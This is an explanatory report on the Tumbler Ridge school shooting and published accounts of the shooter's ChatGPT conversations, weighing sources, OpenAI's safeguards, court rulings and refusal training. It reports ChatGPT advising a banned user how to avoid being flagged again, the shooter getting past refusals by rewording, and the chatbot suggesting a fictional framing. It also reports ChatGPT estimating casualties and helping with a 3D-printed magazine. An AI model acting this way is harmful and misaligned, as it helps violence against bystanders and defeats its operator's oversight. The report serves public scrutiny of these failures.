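# How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter: The Published Account, Its Evidence and Its Consequences

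## What happened in Tumbler Ridge, and where does the article come from?

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, a small mining town in northeastern British Columbia, Canada. Before the attack, she had long conversations about violence with ChatGPT, a chatbot made by the American company OpenAI. OpenAI noticed some of these conversations and banned one of her accounts in June 2025 without telling the police. She kept using ChatGPT through a second account.

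ChatGPT's replies to the shooter were not public until 24 September 2026, when the journalist Mark Follman quoted from the conversations in the U.S. magazine Mother Jones. The British Columbia news site The Tyee republished the article on 3 November as *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026). By then, victims' families, survivors and the provincial government were suing OpenAI over the conversations.

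### The attack

Tumbler Ridge had 2,399 residents at the 2021 census. It lies about 415 miles (670 kilometres) northeast of Vancouver, according to a New York Times report reposted by the victims' law firm, Edelson. The shooter first killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at the family home. She then drove to her former school, Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, and killed a 39-year-old education assistant, whom some reports describe as a teacher, and five students aged 12 and 13.

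The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town, received the call from the school at about 2:20 p.m. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, said officers were there within two minutes. The shooter fired at them, retreated into an empty room and shot herself. The police learned of the killings at the house only after the call from the school. The attack was Canada's deadliest school shooting since the one at the École Polytechnique in Montreal in 1989.

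Reports put the number of dead at eight or nine, depending on whether they count the shooter. There were eight victims, two at the house and six at the school. JURIST's *British Columbia chief coroner orders inquest into Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) includes the shooter and gives nine. Early reports also mistakenly counted a victim who survived.

The number of injured is less settled. The best-supported figure is 27 people treated for injuries, which is the only exact count and is close to the rounder ones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) gives about 25, which it attributes to Canadian police, and the NPR report that Michigan Public (2026) carried in April gives around two dozen. Only two of the 27 had gunshot wounds, one of them a 12-year-old girl whose brain injury has left her permanently disabled. The other 25 were hurt in other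 ways, which may explain the lower figure.

The RCMP had answered several mental-health calls about the shooter, the last in spring 2025. At some point in the two years before the attack, they had also seized guns from the home, then returned them when the lawful owner petitioned. OpenAI's ban in June 2025 came shortly after a police visit, so a warning from the company would have reached a police force that already knew the household.

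The day after the attack, the RCMP said it believed the shooter had acted alone. In October 2026, U.S. prosecutors charged a man in Washington state with conspiracy to murder, alleging that he had given her advice and money and had agreed to broadcast the attack. If the allegation is right, ChatGPT was not the only place where she discussed her plans, which makes it harder to tell what difference the chatbot made.

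### How a conversation can end with the police

OpenAI's safeguards (everything it does to stop harmful use of ChatGPT) work in several stages. News reports about Tumbler Ridge often treat these stages as one, so it helps to know which stages operated on which account.

OpenAI trains the model behind ChatGPT to decline harmful requests, so a person who asks for help with an attack should get a refusal. But a refusal covers only that one reply. The user keeps the account and can reword the request and send it again a few seconds later. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that, according to Follman, ChatGPT sometimes refused the shooter's requests, and she got past the refusals by repeating or slightly changing what she had typed.

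Flagging is a separate process in which software scans conversations for possible breaches of OpenAI's rules and marks the ones that look suspicious. The software can flag a conversation even if ChatGPT answered every question, and it can miss one in which ChatGPT refused. A flag is only a suspicion, since a crime novelist and someone planning a crime may type very similar things. According to one of the lawsuits described in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026), the system flagged the shooter's first account for "gun violence activity and planning".

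A flagged conversation can go to human reviewers. At OpenAI, these are the Intelligence and Investigations team, who can read the stored logs of what users typed and how the chatbot answered. They can look at a pattern over days, whereas a refusal responds to a request as it arrives. In June 2025, a group of staff, about a dozen according to the Wall Street Journal, debated whether to notify the police, as Mother Jones (2026) recounted in an earlier article on the case.

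If a user breaks the rules, OpenAI can ban the account, but the person can still open another. The company has systems meant to catch people who do this, but they did not catch the shooter. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president for global policy, acknowledged this in paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

The last stage is referral, in which the company passes a user's details and conversations to the police on its own initiative. This differs from handing over records when investigators ask for them, which usually happens after a crime. The RCMP said in September that every company it had approached for information about the attack had complied, as The Canadian Press reported in *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026). OpenAI could have referred the first account to the police in June 2025, eight months before anyone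 died. At the time, it required signs of a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and its leaders decided that the account fell short of this threshold.

OpenAI flagged, reviewed and banned the first account, but went no further. Much less is public about the second. OpenAI says it discovered that account only after the RCMP had named the shooter. Follman has asked the company whether its systems ever flagged the second account and, if so, what anyone did about it, but OpenAI has declined to answer his questions. Either the scanning missed a user whose earlier conversations it had caught, or it flagged the account and the failure came in what happened next. So far, the only safeguard that Follman's reporting shows at work on the second account is ChatGPT's refusals, and he reports that the shooter got around them.

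### The sequence of events

- **June 2025:** OpenAI's software flags the first account. Staff review it, and the company bans it without a referral.
- **10 February 2026:** The shooter kills eight people and herself.
- **About 20 February:** The Wall Street Journal reports that OpenAI employees had considered alerting the police the previous June. The RCMP confirms that the company got in touch after the attack, according to iNFOnews' *OpenAI contacted RCMP about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account after attack*.
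- **26 February:** OpenAI discloses the second account.
- **March:** British Columbia's chief coroner orders an inquest, which will also examine the part that artificial intelligence played.
- **Late April:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologises to the town for the company's failure to alert the police, as Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*, reports. Days later, families of seven victims sue the company and Altman.
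- **September:** Survivors and witnesses file 30 more lawsuits on 2 September, and the province brings its own case the same month.
- **24 September:** Mother Jones publishes the Follman article.
- **3 November:** The Tyee publishes it in British Columbia.
- **About 23 November:** Mother Jones publishes a second report by Follman on the conversations.
- **3 December:** A federal judge in California orders the release of the chat logs on 8 December, with passages on weapons and explosives held back, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

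In the seven months between the Wall Street Journal's report and Follman's, the public argument was almost entirely about OpenAI's conduct, especially what its staff had seen and why nobody had called the police. People outside the company and the investigation knew that the shooter had written about gun violence, but very little about how ChatGPT had replied. Follman drew attention to those replies and showed that the shooter's second account, about which OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing, held material at least as troubling as the first.

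### Follman, Mother Jones and The Tyee

Mother Jones is a U.S. magazine with a long record of investigative reporting. It advertises its newsletter as news from a source "not owned and controlled by oligarchs", which suggests that it is critical of large companies. Follman is its national affairs editor. According to Longreads (2026), he has reported on mass shootings and efforts to prevent them for more than a decade, and has recently extended that work to artificial intelligence.

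In the spring of 2026 he tested ChatGPT himself. He asked it about rifles while mentioning well-known school massacres, to see how easily a person planning violence could get help, and his article described the limits of the protections that AI companies had recently added. So by the time he wrote about the Tumbler Ridge conversations, he had unusual knowledge of how such attacks develop and had published a view of how well chatbots guard against them. Both may have influenced which passages he chose to quote, but they don't affect whether his quotations are accurate.

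The Tyee is an online news outlet that covers British Columbia. Its publisher, Jeanette Ageson, says it is 23 years old and gets roughly half of its budget from contributions by more than 10,000 readers. The attack happened in the province and the provincial government brought the lawsuit, so the site had an obvious reason to want the article.

The Tyee's article is almost certainly a reprint of the one in Mother Jones. Its byline credits Follman alone, with no sign of reporting by The Tyee's own staff. The text under the headline is a remark by the chatbot that ends with the advice to "be clever about it", and The Canadian Press had quoted the same remark from the Mother Jones article on 26 September. The file name of the main picture begins with "MJ", presumably for Mother Jones. The article cannot be a reprint of Follman's second report, which deals largely with 3D-printed weapon accessories,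 because Joveski (2026), in *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*, covered that report as new on 24 November, three weeks after The Tyee's publication.

The Tyee's web address for the article has "Helped" where the headline has "Advised". Web addresses often preserve a working title, so an editor may have changed the verb before publication. If so, the change was sensible. "Advised" describes what the chatbot wrote, which can be checked against the chat logs, while "helped" also implies that the advice made a difference to the attack, which is much harder to show.

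It is unclear whether The Tyee changed the body of the article. It may have updated a sentence or added an editor's note, since U.S. prosecutors brought the conspiracy charge in the nearly six weeks between the two publications, but a light edit of that sort would not make the article a second investigation. The Tyee's decision to run it shows that its editors found Follman's work credible enough to put before the readers closest to the attack, but it does not add a second source for the conversations. Neither do the September stories by The Canadian Press and CTV, which quote the chatbot from Follman's article. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) appeared within hours of the Mother Jones publication, and readers could easily have seen the same few quotations in several places that week and taken them for separate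 confirmations, although they all came from Follman's reporting.

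## What does the article say ChatGPT told the shooter?

Follman reports that ChatGPT talked with the shooter at length about mass killing, advised her on how to avoid being flagged again after OpenAI banned her, and discussed using a firearm in a classroom after first refusing to. His second report, in November, adds that ChatGPT helped her with 3D-printed gun parts. He bases both reports on portions of the chat logs and on unnamed sources. News coverage of his work gives exact dates only for the final exchanges, so the order of the others is partly inferred.

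### The first account and the shopping mall

Before September, the public had only general descriptions of what the shooter typed into her first account. In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI mentioned only a violation of its usage policy. In April, Mother Jones described "extensive activity" involving scenarios of gun violence.

According to The Canadian Press's summary of the Follman article, the shooter asked ChatGPT for advice about mass-killing scenarios in which the target was a real, famous shopping mall, and OpenAI closed the account because of this.

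That description adds two details. The first is that the shooter was asking for advice, whereas Mother Jones had written in April of a user "describing" scenarios. A novelist might do either, but a request for advice invites the chatbot to contribute ideas, which could help someone plan an attack. The second is that the location was real. Plenty of novels are set in real buildings, so this doesn't settle what she intended, but an answer about a real building is easier to misuse than one about an invented building. Together, these details make the first account look more serious than the earlier descriptions did. They fall well short of showing that she meant to attack the mall, and the coverage mentions no step she took towards doing so.

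The Canadian Press and CTV quote ChatGPT only from the second account. Neither reports whether ChatGPT refused the mall requests, played along or gave real advice. The flag doesn't show which, because OpenAI's software can flag a conversation whatever the chatbot replies. Almost everything the public knows about ChatGPT's side of the conversations therefore comes from the second account.

### What ChatGPT said about the ban

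The shooter logged in with the second account and told ChatGPT what had happened to the first. According to Follman, the chatbot explained why her earlier conversations had been flagged and advised her on how to present violent material without being flagged again, adding, "You can still be twisted. Just be clever about it."

Follman told Vennavally-Rao that he found this "quite astonishing". But ChatGPT probably did not have access to OpenAI's records of the ban. A chatbot normally works from the current conversation, anything the service has saved from the same user's earlier chats, and what the model learned in training. Its explanation of the flag was most likely an educated guess based on what the shooter told it, and its advice may have been wrong about how OpenAI's scanning works. OpenAI won't say whether the second account was ever flagged, so it is unknown whether the advice prevented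 that.

The exchange also means that the shooter had identified herself, on OpenAI's own service, as someone the company had banned. Staff don't normally see a conversation unless something sends it to them, but a system that searched the chat logs for users who mention an earlier ban for violent content could in principle have found this one.

It is unclear whether the shooter asked for this advice. In Vennavally-Rao's summary, the shooter told ChatGPT about the ban, and the chatbot explained the flag and then gave its advice. She may have asked how to avoid a second ban, which ChatGPT should have declined to answer, or she may have only complained about the first, in which case ChatGPT gave the advice without being asked. The second possibility would be worse for OpenAI, because training a model to refuse harmful requests does little good if it offers harmful material unprompted. The chat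 logs due for release on 8 December may show which happened.

On a more innocent reading, ChatGPT may have treated the shooter as a writer of dark fiction who had run into an overcautious filter and reasonably wanted to know how to stay within the rules. The same reply could be harmless for one user and dangerous for another, and the chatbot had no way to check which user it had. However, if the shooter described the ban accurately, ChatGPT had been told that OpenAI had closed an account over violent content. That was a good reason for caution, which the quoted reply doesn't show.

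### Refusals that gave way

ChatGPT refused some of the shooter's requests, but she got it to comply by repeating or rewording them. Follman adds that she reworded them the way ChatGPT had advised.

If Follman is right, ChatGPT's advice about avoiding flags also helped the shooter get past the model's refusals, which normally work separately from flagging.

In one such exchange described in the coverage, the shooter asked for a scenario involving an attack on a college campus, and ChatGPT declined. She changed the wording slightly, and it complied. Its reply discussed how effective a particular firearm would be in a crowded classroom and estimated how many people an attacker might hit.

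She had asked for a scenario, but the passages that The Canadian Press and CTV quote have no characters or plot. They assess a weapon in admiring language and give the casualty estimate in terms of what "you" might do. That "you" could mean anyone, and the rest of the reply may have been more like fiction. Still, someone who wanted a practical assessment would have got one from the quoted sentences.

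The estimate was probably unreliable. A language model can produce a confident number without a sound calculation, and the outcome of a real attack depends on many things the chatbot could not know. But even a bad estimate can do harm, because it may make an attack seem more feasible to someone considering one.

These exchanges are set in a famous mall and on a college campus. The shooter later attacked her old school in a small town. So the published exchanges show an interest in killing people in crowded public places, but a reader could not have predicted from them where she would do it. Follman has quoted only a small part of what he read, and the full logs may contain something closer to the actual target.

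### Images, notoriety and the day of the attack

Much of what Follman describes is the shooter's side of the conversations. He told Vennavally-Rao that in the accounts the shooter discussed guns and explosives, described mass murder in long fantasies, and wrote about gaining notoriety through the press and the internet. She had also uploaded graphic images, some of deadly violence against others and some of self-harm.

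He refers to "these accounts" together without saying which one held the images, and this matters for judging OpenAI. If she uploaded them to the first account, the employees who reviewed it in June 2025 may have seen them when they debated calling the police. If she uploaded them to the second, OpenAI's scanning systems had violent pictures as well as violent text to detect, and the company's failure to notice the account is harder to explain.

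The coverage does not report how ChatGPT responded to the images or to the talk of notoriety. The chatbot might have urged her to get help, changed the subject or carried on as before, and the fact that she raised a subject is not evidence for any of these responses.

Harrison Dupré (2026), in *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice to a School Shooter*, writes that the shooter spent months using ChatGPT to imagine mass murder and that the chatbot appears to have been her "close confidant". "Confidant" is Harrison Dupré's interpretation. It fits the range of subjects the shooter reportedly discussed with ChatGPT, including self-harm, but may overstate ChatGPT's importance to her if she was also confiding in the man U.S. prosecutors have charged.

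The last exchanges took place on the day of the attack. Follman reports that they were about when shootings occur during school hours and when past high-profile shootings took place. The coverage does not include ChatGPT's answers or make clear whether the shooter had killed her mother and half-brother by then.

She may have been choosing a time. She may also have been comparing herself with earlier attackers, which would fit the talk of notoriety. Her questions were about public history, and a journalist or school safety officer could have good reasons to ask them. They are alarming mainly because of what came before them in the account, so a safeguard that judged each message separately would have had little reason to stop them.

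### The November report on 3D-printed parts

Follman's second report, as Joveski summarises it, is that ChatGPT advised the shooter on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the attack. The advice included how to test a magazine (the part of a gun that holds the ammunition) and find the cause of a fault in it. Joveski doesn't specify which account the shooter used, but given the timing it was probably the second.

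ChatGPT also praised a large-capacity magazine that the shooter had illegally printed with a short form of her first name on the side. According to Follman, the chatbot responded to the design with "That's super cute" and a smiley face.

In the body of the article, Joveski describes ChatGPT helping with accessories, mostly of one kind, and does not describe it helping to make a complete firearm. Some coverage overstates this. Armed with Reason (2026), in *GVPanorama*, an advocacy newsletter about gun violence, writes that ChatGPT's advice helped the shooter "build the guns", and Joveski's own headline refers to making 3D-printed weapons. How much the advice mattered also depends on whether the shooter used any printed part in the attack.

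Even on the narrower description, the November report adds considerably to the September article, because ChatGPT could hardly have taken these requests for fiction. A user who asks why a part she has printed isn't working has an object in front of her. Everything in the September article could, in principle, have been imaginary, since a user who asks about a campus attack may be writing a story.

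ChatGPT might have interpreted a request for help with a faulty part, seen alone, as coming from a hobbyist with no wish to hurt anybody. Many U.S. states allow large-capacity magazines, and plenty of people there make gun parts at home. Canada's rules are much stricter, but the coverage doesn't indicate whether ChatGPT had information about where the shooter lived.

The rest of the account makes that reading hard to sustain. Armed with Reason quotes Follman as writing that "during the same time period" the shooter used ChatGPT to discuss homemade explosives, suicide and "graphic narrative fantasies about mass shootings". Joveski adds that some of the fantasies involved torturing victims. So over the same months, ChatGPT was helping the shooter with a real weapon part and taking part in stories about mass murder. Follman's phrase doesn't specify whether this happened within single conversations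 or in separate ones. If they were separate, ChatGPT may have handled each request without reference to the others, depending on what the service carried over between chats. In either case, OpenAI could have looked at the shooter's whole account.

Joveski and Armed with Reason both use the word "discuss" for the conversations about explosives and suicide, but neither describes ChatGPT's replies. A discussion of suicide could mean that the chatbot repeatedly gave out a crisis line number, or it could mean something much worse. The allegation about weapon parts is firmer, because Joveski reports what the chatbot did.

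### Four kinds of response

Politicians and journalists have mostly called ChatGPT's responses "advice" or "coaching". The conversations contain at least four kinds of response (information, encouragement, shared fantasy and advice on avoiding detection), and a single reply can combine several. "You can still be twisted" encourages the shooter to go on, while "just be clever about it" is about not getting caught. The distinction matters because an argument that excuses one kind may not excuse the others.

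**Information** includes the assessment of a firearm in a classroom, the help with the faulty magazine and whatever ChatGPT answered about the timing of past shootings. The defence that she could have found the same information elsewhere is strong for the timing of past shootings, which is public record, but weaker for the magazine, because she could not simply look up what was wrong with her own home-made part. She could have asked on a hobbyists' forum, but someone reading her question there might have become suspicious.

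**Encouragement** is different. "That's super cute" gave the shooter no knowledge or skill that she might otherwise have found in a library. Approval from a chatbot could have made her more committed to what she was doing, but that is very hard to establish for any one person, particularly one who has died. My guess is that a single compliment matters little and that months of them could matter more. The published quotations are too few to show how often ChatGPT praised her.

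**Shared fantasy** is the hardest of the four to write a rule about. When a user and a chatbot write a violent story together, the text may look much like a published horror novel, and a ban on such writing would affect a great many harmless users. Threat assessors, who judge whether someone is moving towards violence, generally worry more about a violent fantasy that comes with preparation than about a fantasy alone. According to Follman, the shooter had both. This is a reason to look at what else a user is doing, since the story alone may not reveal much.

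Vennavally-Rao reports that ChatGPT gave the shooter **advice on avoiding detection**, with the aim that her content would "never get flagged again". Helping a banned user get around OpenAI's monitoring would be a serious fault in a chatbot even if she had never harmed anyone. The advice could also have made the other three kinds of response more dangerous by lowering the chance that a human reviewer would read them.

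## How well supported is the account?

The quotations in the Follman article are very probably genuine, although nobody who holds the original chat logs has publicly confirmed them word for word. OpenAI has confirmed the events around the conversations, including the ban and the second account. The public evidence of what ChatGPT wrote consists of Follman's reporting and, since 3 December, a federal judge's ruling that supports parts of it.

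### Follman's sources

Follman did not say in the September article how he had obtained the conversations, which The Canadian Press pointed out the same day. The next day he told Vennavally-Rao that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the shooter's ChatGPT history and spoken with several sources who knew about the matter.

Follman's account therefore rests on documents as well as people. That makes it stronger than testimony alone, because a reporter copying from a log is less likely to get the wording wrong than a source recalling a conversation. But the coverage does not report whether he had his own copies of the material he "reviewed" or was shown it on a screen, or how he checked that it was authentic.

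Follman's sources had obvious reasons to stay anonymous, given a police investigation and dozens of lawsuits. Anyone who had access to the logs by September probably had a stake in how the public saw the case. A source who wanted to damage OpenAI could have shown him the worst conversations and withheld those in which ChatGPT responded well. Such a selection would distort the overall picture even if every quotation were accurate.

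Forgery is much less likely, because OpenAI holds the originals and could easily expose a fake. It also had plenty of warning. Follman said the day after publication that he had spent months sending the company detailed questions and asking for interviews. OpenAI has also confirmed an earlier leak about the same case, Mother Jones noted in April. That leak, first reported by The Wall Street Journal, described how the company had handled the shooter's first account.

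### What OpenAI, the police and politicians have said

OpenAI declined to answer any of Follman's questions and did not respond to several requests from The Canadian Press. McIntyre (2026), in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*, reports that in November the company did not immediately reply to questions about its latest court filings. The coverage up to 5 December contains no statement from OpenAI that confirms or disputes any of the quotations.

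On 2 September, Bond reported that OpenAI denied its global affairs team had blocked staff recommendations to alert the police. The lawsuits had therefore not stopped the company from answering accusations in public, so its silence about the quotations three weeks later counts in Follman's favour. It counts only slightly, because OpenAI could deny a claim about its own managers without discussing a user's conversations, whereas disputing one quotation would invite questions about all the others.

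We can learn even less from OpenAI's motion of 18 November to dismiss the lawsuits. The company argued that the law protects conversations with chatbots and that it had no duty to warn the police. A U.S. court deciding such a motion generally assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true, so OpenAI didn't need to dispute the allegations about what ChatGPT wrote. Its silence on them isn't an admission.

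The RCMP probably has the logs. In February its spokesman, Staff Sergeant Kris Clark, said that investigators were reviewing electronic devices and online activity, according to MCAC's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026), a news story circulated by a Maryland state agency. In September, The Canadian Press asked whether the police had seen the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. Clark said in general terms that companies had complied with requests for information, but he did not confirm that the police had seen the conversations or comment on whether Follman had quoted them correctly.

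Canadian politicians reacted strongly, but their reactions do not confirm that the quotations are accurate, because they were responding to the article. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, called the account "horrifying" and declined to discuss its details because of the police investigation. His office said he had not previously known of these conversations, which is evidence that OpenAI had told the federal government little. Premier David Eby made his comments conditional on the reporting being accurate. Niki Sharma, then B.C.'s attorney general, said the September article shocked her. The province had sued OpenAI only days earlier, so her shock suggests that she had not seen the conversations either.

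The Canadian Press has followed the story closely and has always qualified its descriptions of the chats. In September it wrote of "alleged interactions". In November, *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's AI chats 'deeply disturbing'* (Owen, 2026) referred to the shooter's "apparent" conversations about guns, and in December the agency still wrote that she "reportedly" had conversations. It seems the agency had not been able to check the logs itself.

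### The judge's ruling

The closest thing to independent confirmation is a court ruling from 3 December. OpenAI and Sam Altman wanted the logs in the court file to stay sealed. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley, of the federal court for the Northern District of California, ruled that they had not shown specific, compelling reasons. According to The Canadian Press, she found a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" because media coverage had already made many of the communications public.

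Her reasoning makes sense only if the published quotations broadly match the logs. If Follman's sources had given him invented conversations, the real ones would not be public. OpenAI would also have had a strong reason to say the published ones were invented, but the arguments The Canadian Press lists are about B.C. privacy law, the RCMP investigation and a U.S. statute on stored electronic communications, and none is that the press got the conversations wrong.

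The ruling also supports Follman's reporting on weapons. At the plaintiffs' request, Corley withheld conversations that involved "tactical advice and operational guidance" for making explosives or other weapons. This goes further than the coverage of Follman's November report, which mentioned only that ChatGPT and the shooter discussed explosives. But the phrase may be the plaintiffs' own, and they have an interest in making the conversations sound as bad as possible.

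Corley was deciding who could read the logs, and she may not have compared them with the Follman article line by line. She stated as fact that the user had identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health, a detail missing from the coverage of Follman's reports. But she wrote "allegedly" when describing how ChatGPT had responded to some of the violent requests.

If the release goes ahead on 8 December, readers will be able to check many of the quotations, but perhaps not the most important ones. The parties have 14 days to discuss a narrow proposal to file the conversations about weapons and explosives under seal. Those conversations almost certainly include the exchanges about the 3D-printed magazine, and might include the much-quoted reply about a firearm in a classroom.

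### Sorting the claims

| Claim | Standing | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI detected the first account and banned it in June 2025 | Confirmed by OpenAI | Its statement in February, reported by Bloomberg, and its letter to Solomon |
| The shooter opened a second account after the ban | Confirmed by OpenAI | The same letter |
| OpenAI discovered the second account only after the attack | Stated by OpenAI | No outside check |
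| Requests about a real shopping mall led to the ban | Follman alone | OpenAI has confirmed only that the account broke its rules on violence |
| ChatGPT advised the shooter on avoiding another flag | Follman alone | Quotations from the logs |
| ChatGPT assessed a firearm's effect in a classroom after first refusing | Follman alone | Quotations from the logs |
| ChatGPT helped with a 3D-printed magazine | Follman alone | The ruling confirms that the logs include conversations about weapons, but not this one |
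| The last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about the timing of shootings | Follman alone | His description |
| Whether OpenAI's systems ever flagged the second account | Unknown | OpenAI declined to answer |
| Which model wrote the replies | Unknown | The coverage does not identify it |
| What the unpublished conversations contain | Unknown | Partial release due on 8 December |

OpenAI's confirmation is stronger evidence for some of these claims than for others. The company had nothing to gain by inventing a ban that it failed to follow up or a second account that its systems missed, so those admissions are easy to believe. BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police* reports that OpenAI revealed the second account in its own letter. The company's statement that it found this account only after the attack is weaker evidence, because OpenAI would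 be in far worse trouble if it had found the account earlier and done nothing. Internal records could settle when OpenAI found it, and the plaintiffs will presumably ask for them.

The account does not name the model that wrote the replies. This matters because OpenAI replaced the main model behind ChatGPT more than once between June 2025 and February 2026, and models differ in how readily they refuse. OpenAI can argue that it has since fixed the problem if an older model wrote the worst replies, but that argument is much weaker if a newer one did. The dates of the exchanges would narrow down which model it was, although ChatGPT has at times let paying users choose an older one.

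### What excerpts can show

A genuine quotation is enough to prove that ChatGPT wrote those words to that user, even without the full logs. If the quotation is accurate, the chatbot told a banned user to "be clever about it". Many of the most serious criticisms of OpenAI depend only on claims of this kind, that its product produced something it never should have.

The published excerpts are weak evidence of how often ChatGPT complied with violent requests. According to McIntyre, the shooter and ChatGPT exchanged thousands of messages. Even if the total were only 2,000 and Follman had quoted 50 of them, readers would have seen 2.5%, and he did not choose them at random. The same quotations could come from logs in which ChatGPT refused nine in ten violent requests, which would suggest that its safeguards mostly worked but failed under persistent pressure, or from logs in which it refused one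 in ten, which would suggest that they hardly worked at all.

The refusals Follman reported make his selection more credible, since a reporter who wanted only to make the chatbot look bad could have left them out. But he saw only "significant portions" of the history. If ChatGPT repeatedly urged the shooter to seek help in the rest, Follman would have had no way of knowing.

Excerpts also lose detail as one outlet repeats another. Vennavally-Rao quotes only the range from ChatGPT's casualty estimate. The Canadian Press includes the end of the same sentence, where the chatbot adds that the number would depend on the circumstances. The longer version is just as disturbing, but it reads less like a confident prediction. Nothing in the shorter version shows that words are missing, and the same could be true of other quotations whose full text is still sealed.

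### Headlines that go further

Several headlines and summaries claim more than Follman's published quotations support. Armed with Reason, for example, writes that ChatGPT's advice helped the shooter "plan the tragedy", but the coverage of Follman's work describes no exchange in which the shooter planned the attack on her old school with ChatGPT.

The full headline of Harrison Dupré's *OpenAI Tried to Hide ChatGPT Giving Extremely Specific Advice* (2026) makes two claims, one of which is that the chatbot advised the shooter on how to maximise casualties. The quoted passages assess a weapon and estimate a number of victims. That is serious, but estimating the number of victims is different from advising someone how to increase it. The Canadian Press' description, "tactical advice", is easier to defend.

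The other claim, that OpenAI "tried to hide" this, depends on whom it was supposedly hiding it from. OpenAI contacted the RCMP itself after the attack, so it did not hide the shooter's use of ChatGPT from the police. It also did not hide the second account from the federal government once it had found it, but it did not disclose what the account contained.

OpenAI's dealings with the province also support the claim. The Post Millennial's *OpenAI failed to disclose Canadian trans shooter's ChatGPT history* reports that the company met B.C. officials the day after the attack and did not mention that it had known about the shooter's conversations. The Post Millennial is a partisan outlet, but it cites a statement by the province. The omission would be evidence of concealment only if OpenAI's representatives at the meeting already knew about the banned account, and the coverage does not establish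 that they did.

OpenAI's behaviour since the headline appeared on 26 September fits it better. In October the company went to court to challenge an order from B.C.'s privacy commissioner to produce documents about the shooting (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). It then fought to keep the chat logs sealed. A company may have legitimate reasons for both, including users' privacy and the fairness of a trial, and asking a judge for secrecy is done openly. "OpenAI refused to disclose" would have been accurate in September, and by December so was "OpenAI fought to keep the logs secret". "Tried to hide" suggests deliberate deception, for which there is still no good public evidence.

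## Why did ChatGPT answer requests it had first refused?

OpenAI has trained ChatGPT to refuse harmful requests, but the training makes refusal likely rather than certain. The model's answer depends on the text it receives, so it may answer a reworded version of a request it had refused, even though the person's intentions are the same. OpenAI also instructs its models to give users the benefit of the doubt when their purpose is unclear. These facts probably explain much of what Follman describes, but not all of it, because at least one of the replies he quotes seems to go beyond what OpenAI's rules allowed.

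### How a model learns to refuse

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing. At that stage it has no particular tendency to refuse anything and will continue a violent passage as readily as a recipe. The developer then trains it further on conversations. In one common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's replies, and training makes the kinds of reply they rate highly more likely. If the raters prefer a refusal when a user asks for help with an attack, the model becomes more likely to refuse that request and similar ones.

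OpenAI sets out the behaviour it wants in the Model Spec, a public document that it has revised several times. It published the first draft, the *Large Language Model Spec*, in May 2024 and intended it as guidelines for the researchers and data labellers who produce this training material. It was also working on ways for models to learn from the document directly.

No training set can include every possible request, so the model has to generalise from the examples it has seen. It usually refuses a blunt request for help with a murder, because many of those examples are similar. Near the boundary between acceptable and harmful requests, small differences in wording can change the result. Chatbots also normally choose their words with some randomness, so the same borderline request can be refused once and answered the next time. Getting an answer after a refusal doesn't show that the user was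 especially skilled, because the model may have been close to answering from the start.

ChatGPT also depends on what users reveal about their age and state of mind. Judge Corley wrote that this user had identified herself as a minor struggling with her mental health, and OpenAI's rules let the company set different limits for users of different ages. But it is unclear whether she gave her age in the same conversations as the violent requests, or whether the service would have carried that information from one chat to another.

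### What OpenAI's rules allowed

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), dated 27 October 2025, is probably a better guide to the conversations Follman quotes than the April 2025 version, which OpenAI published two months before it banned the first account. The October version appeared while the shooter could have been using the second account. However, the dates of most of the quoted exchanges are not public.

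In its October 2025 rules, under the heading "Assume best intentions", OpenAI tells the model to interpret ambiguous requests charitably and never to refuse unless they require it. If a user's intent is unclear and no other rule forbids the answer, the model should typically comply. It should not ask users what they intend in order to decide whether to refuse. OpenAI doesn't explain this last instruction, but a dishonest user could lie, and an honest one might feel accused.

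OpenAI sets two main limits on help with violence. The model must not give detailed, actionable steps for hurting people, whatever reason the user gives. It must also refuse to help anyone who indicates an illicit purpose, even with information it would give someone else.

OpenAI illustrates the second limit with a question about geometry. ChatGPT should refuse a user who says they want to build a spherical bomb and asks for its volume, but it should give the formula to a user who asks the same question without mentioning a plan to build one. The distinction is sensible in this example because the formula is in any school textbook. But it makes refusal depend on what users reveal, and many mass shooters take steps to conceal their intent, as Mother Jones noted in its account of Follman's test of ChatGPT.

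OpenAI accepts that, under its approach, a model will sometimes give information in one framing that it would refuse in another, and calls this "not ideal". In its example, a shopkeeper asks how thieves steal, and a thief could use the same answer. OpenAI classes the thief's use as misuse by a person, which it can deal with by acting against the account.

Fiction is difficult because it gives an innocent reason for almost any violent request. The October 2025 rules allow extreme gore in artistic, scientific, historical and news contexts, but make no such exception for actionable instructions. A novelist can therefore get a bloody, frightening scene and the killer's thoughts, but not a method that would work. This written distinction is clear but much harder to apply in a conversation, because realistic fiction uses practical detail and a "scenario" can be either a scene or a plan. According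 to The Canadian Press, Mother Jones reported that the chatbot itself recommended a fictional framing to the shooter.

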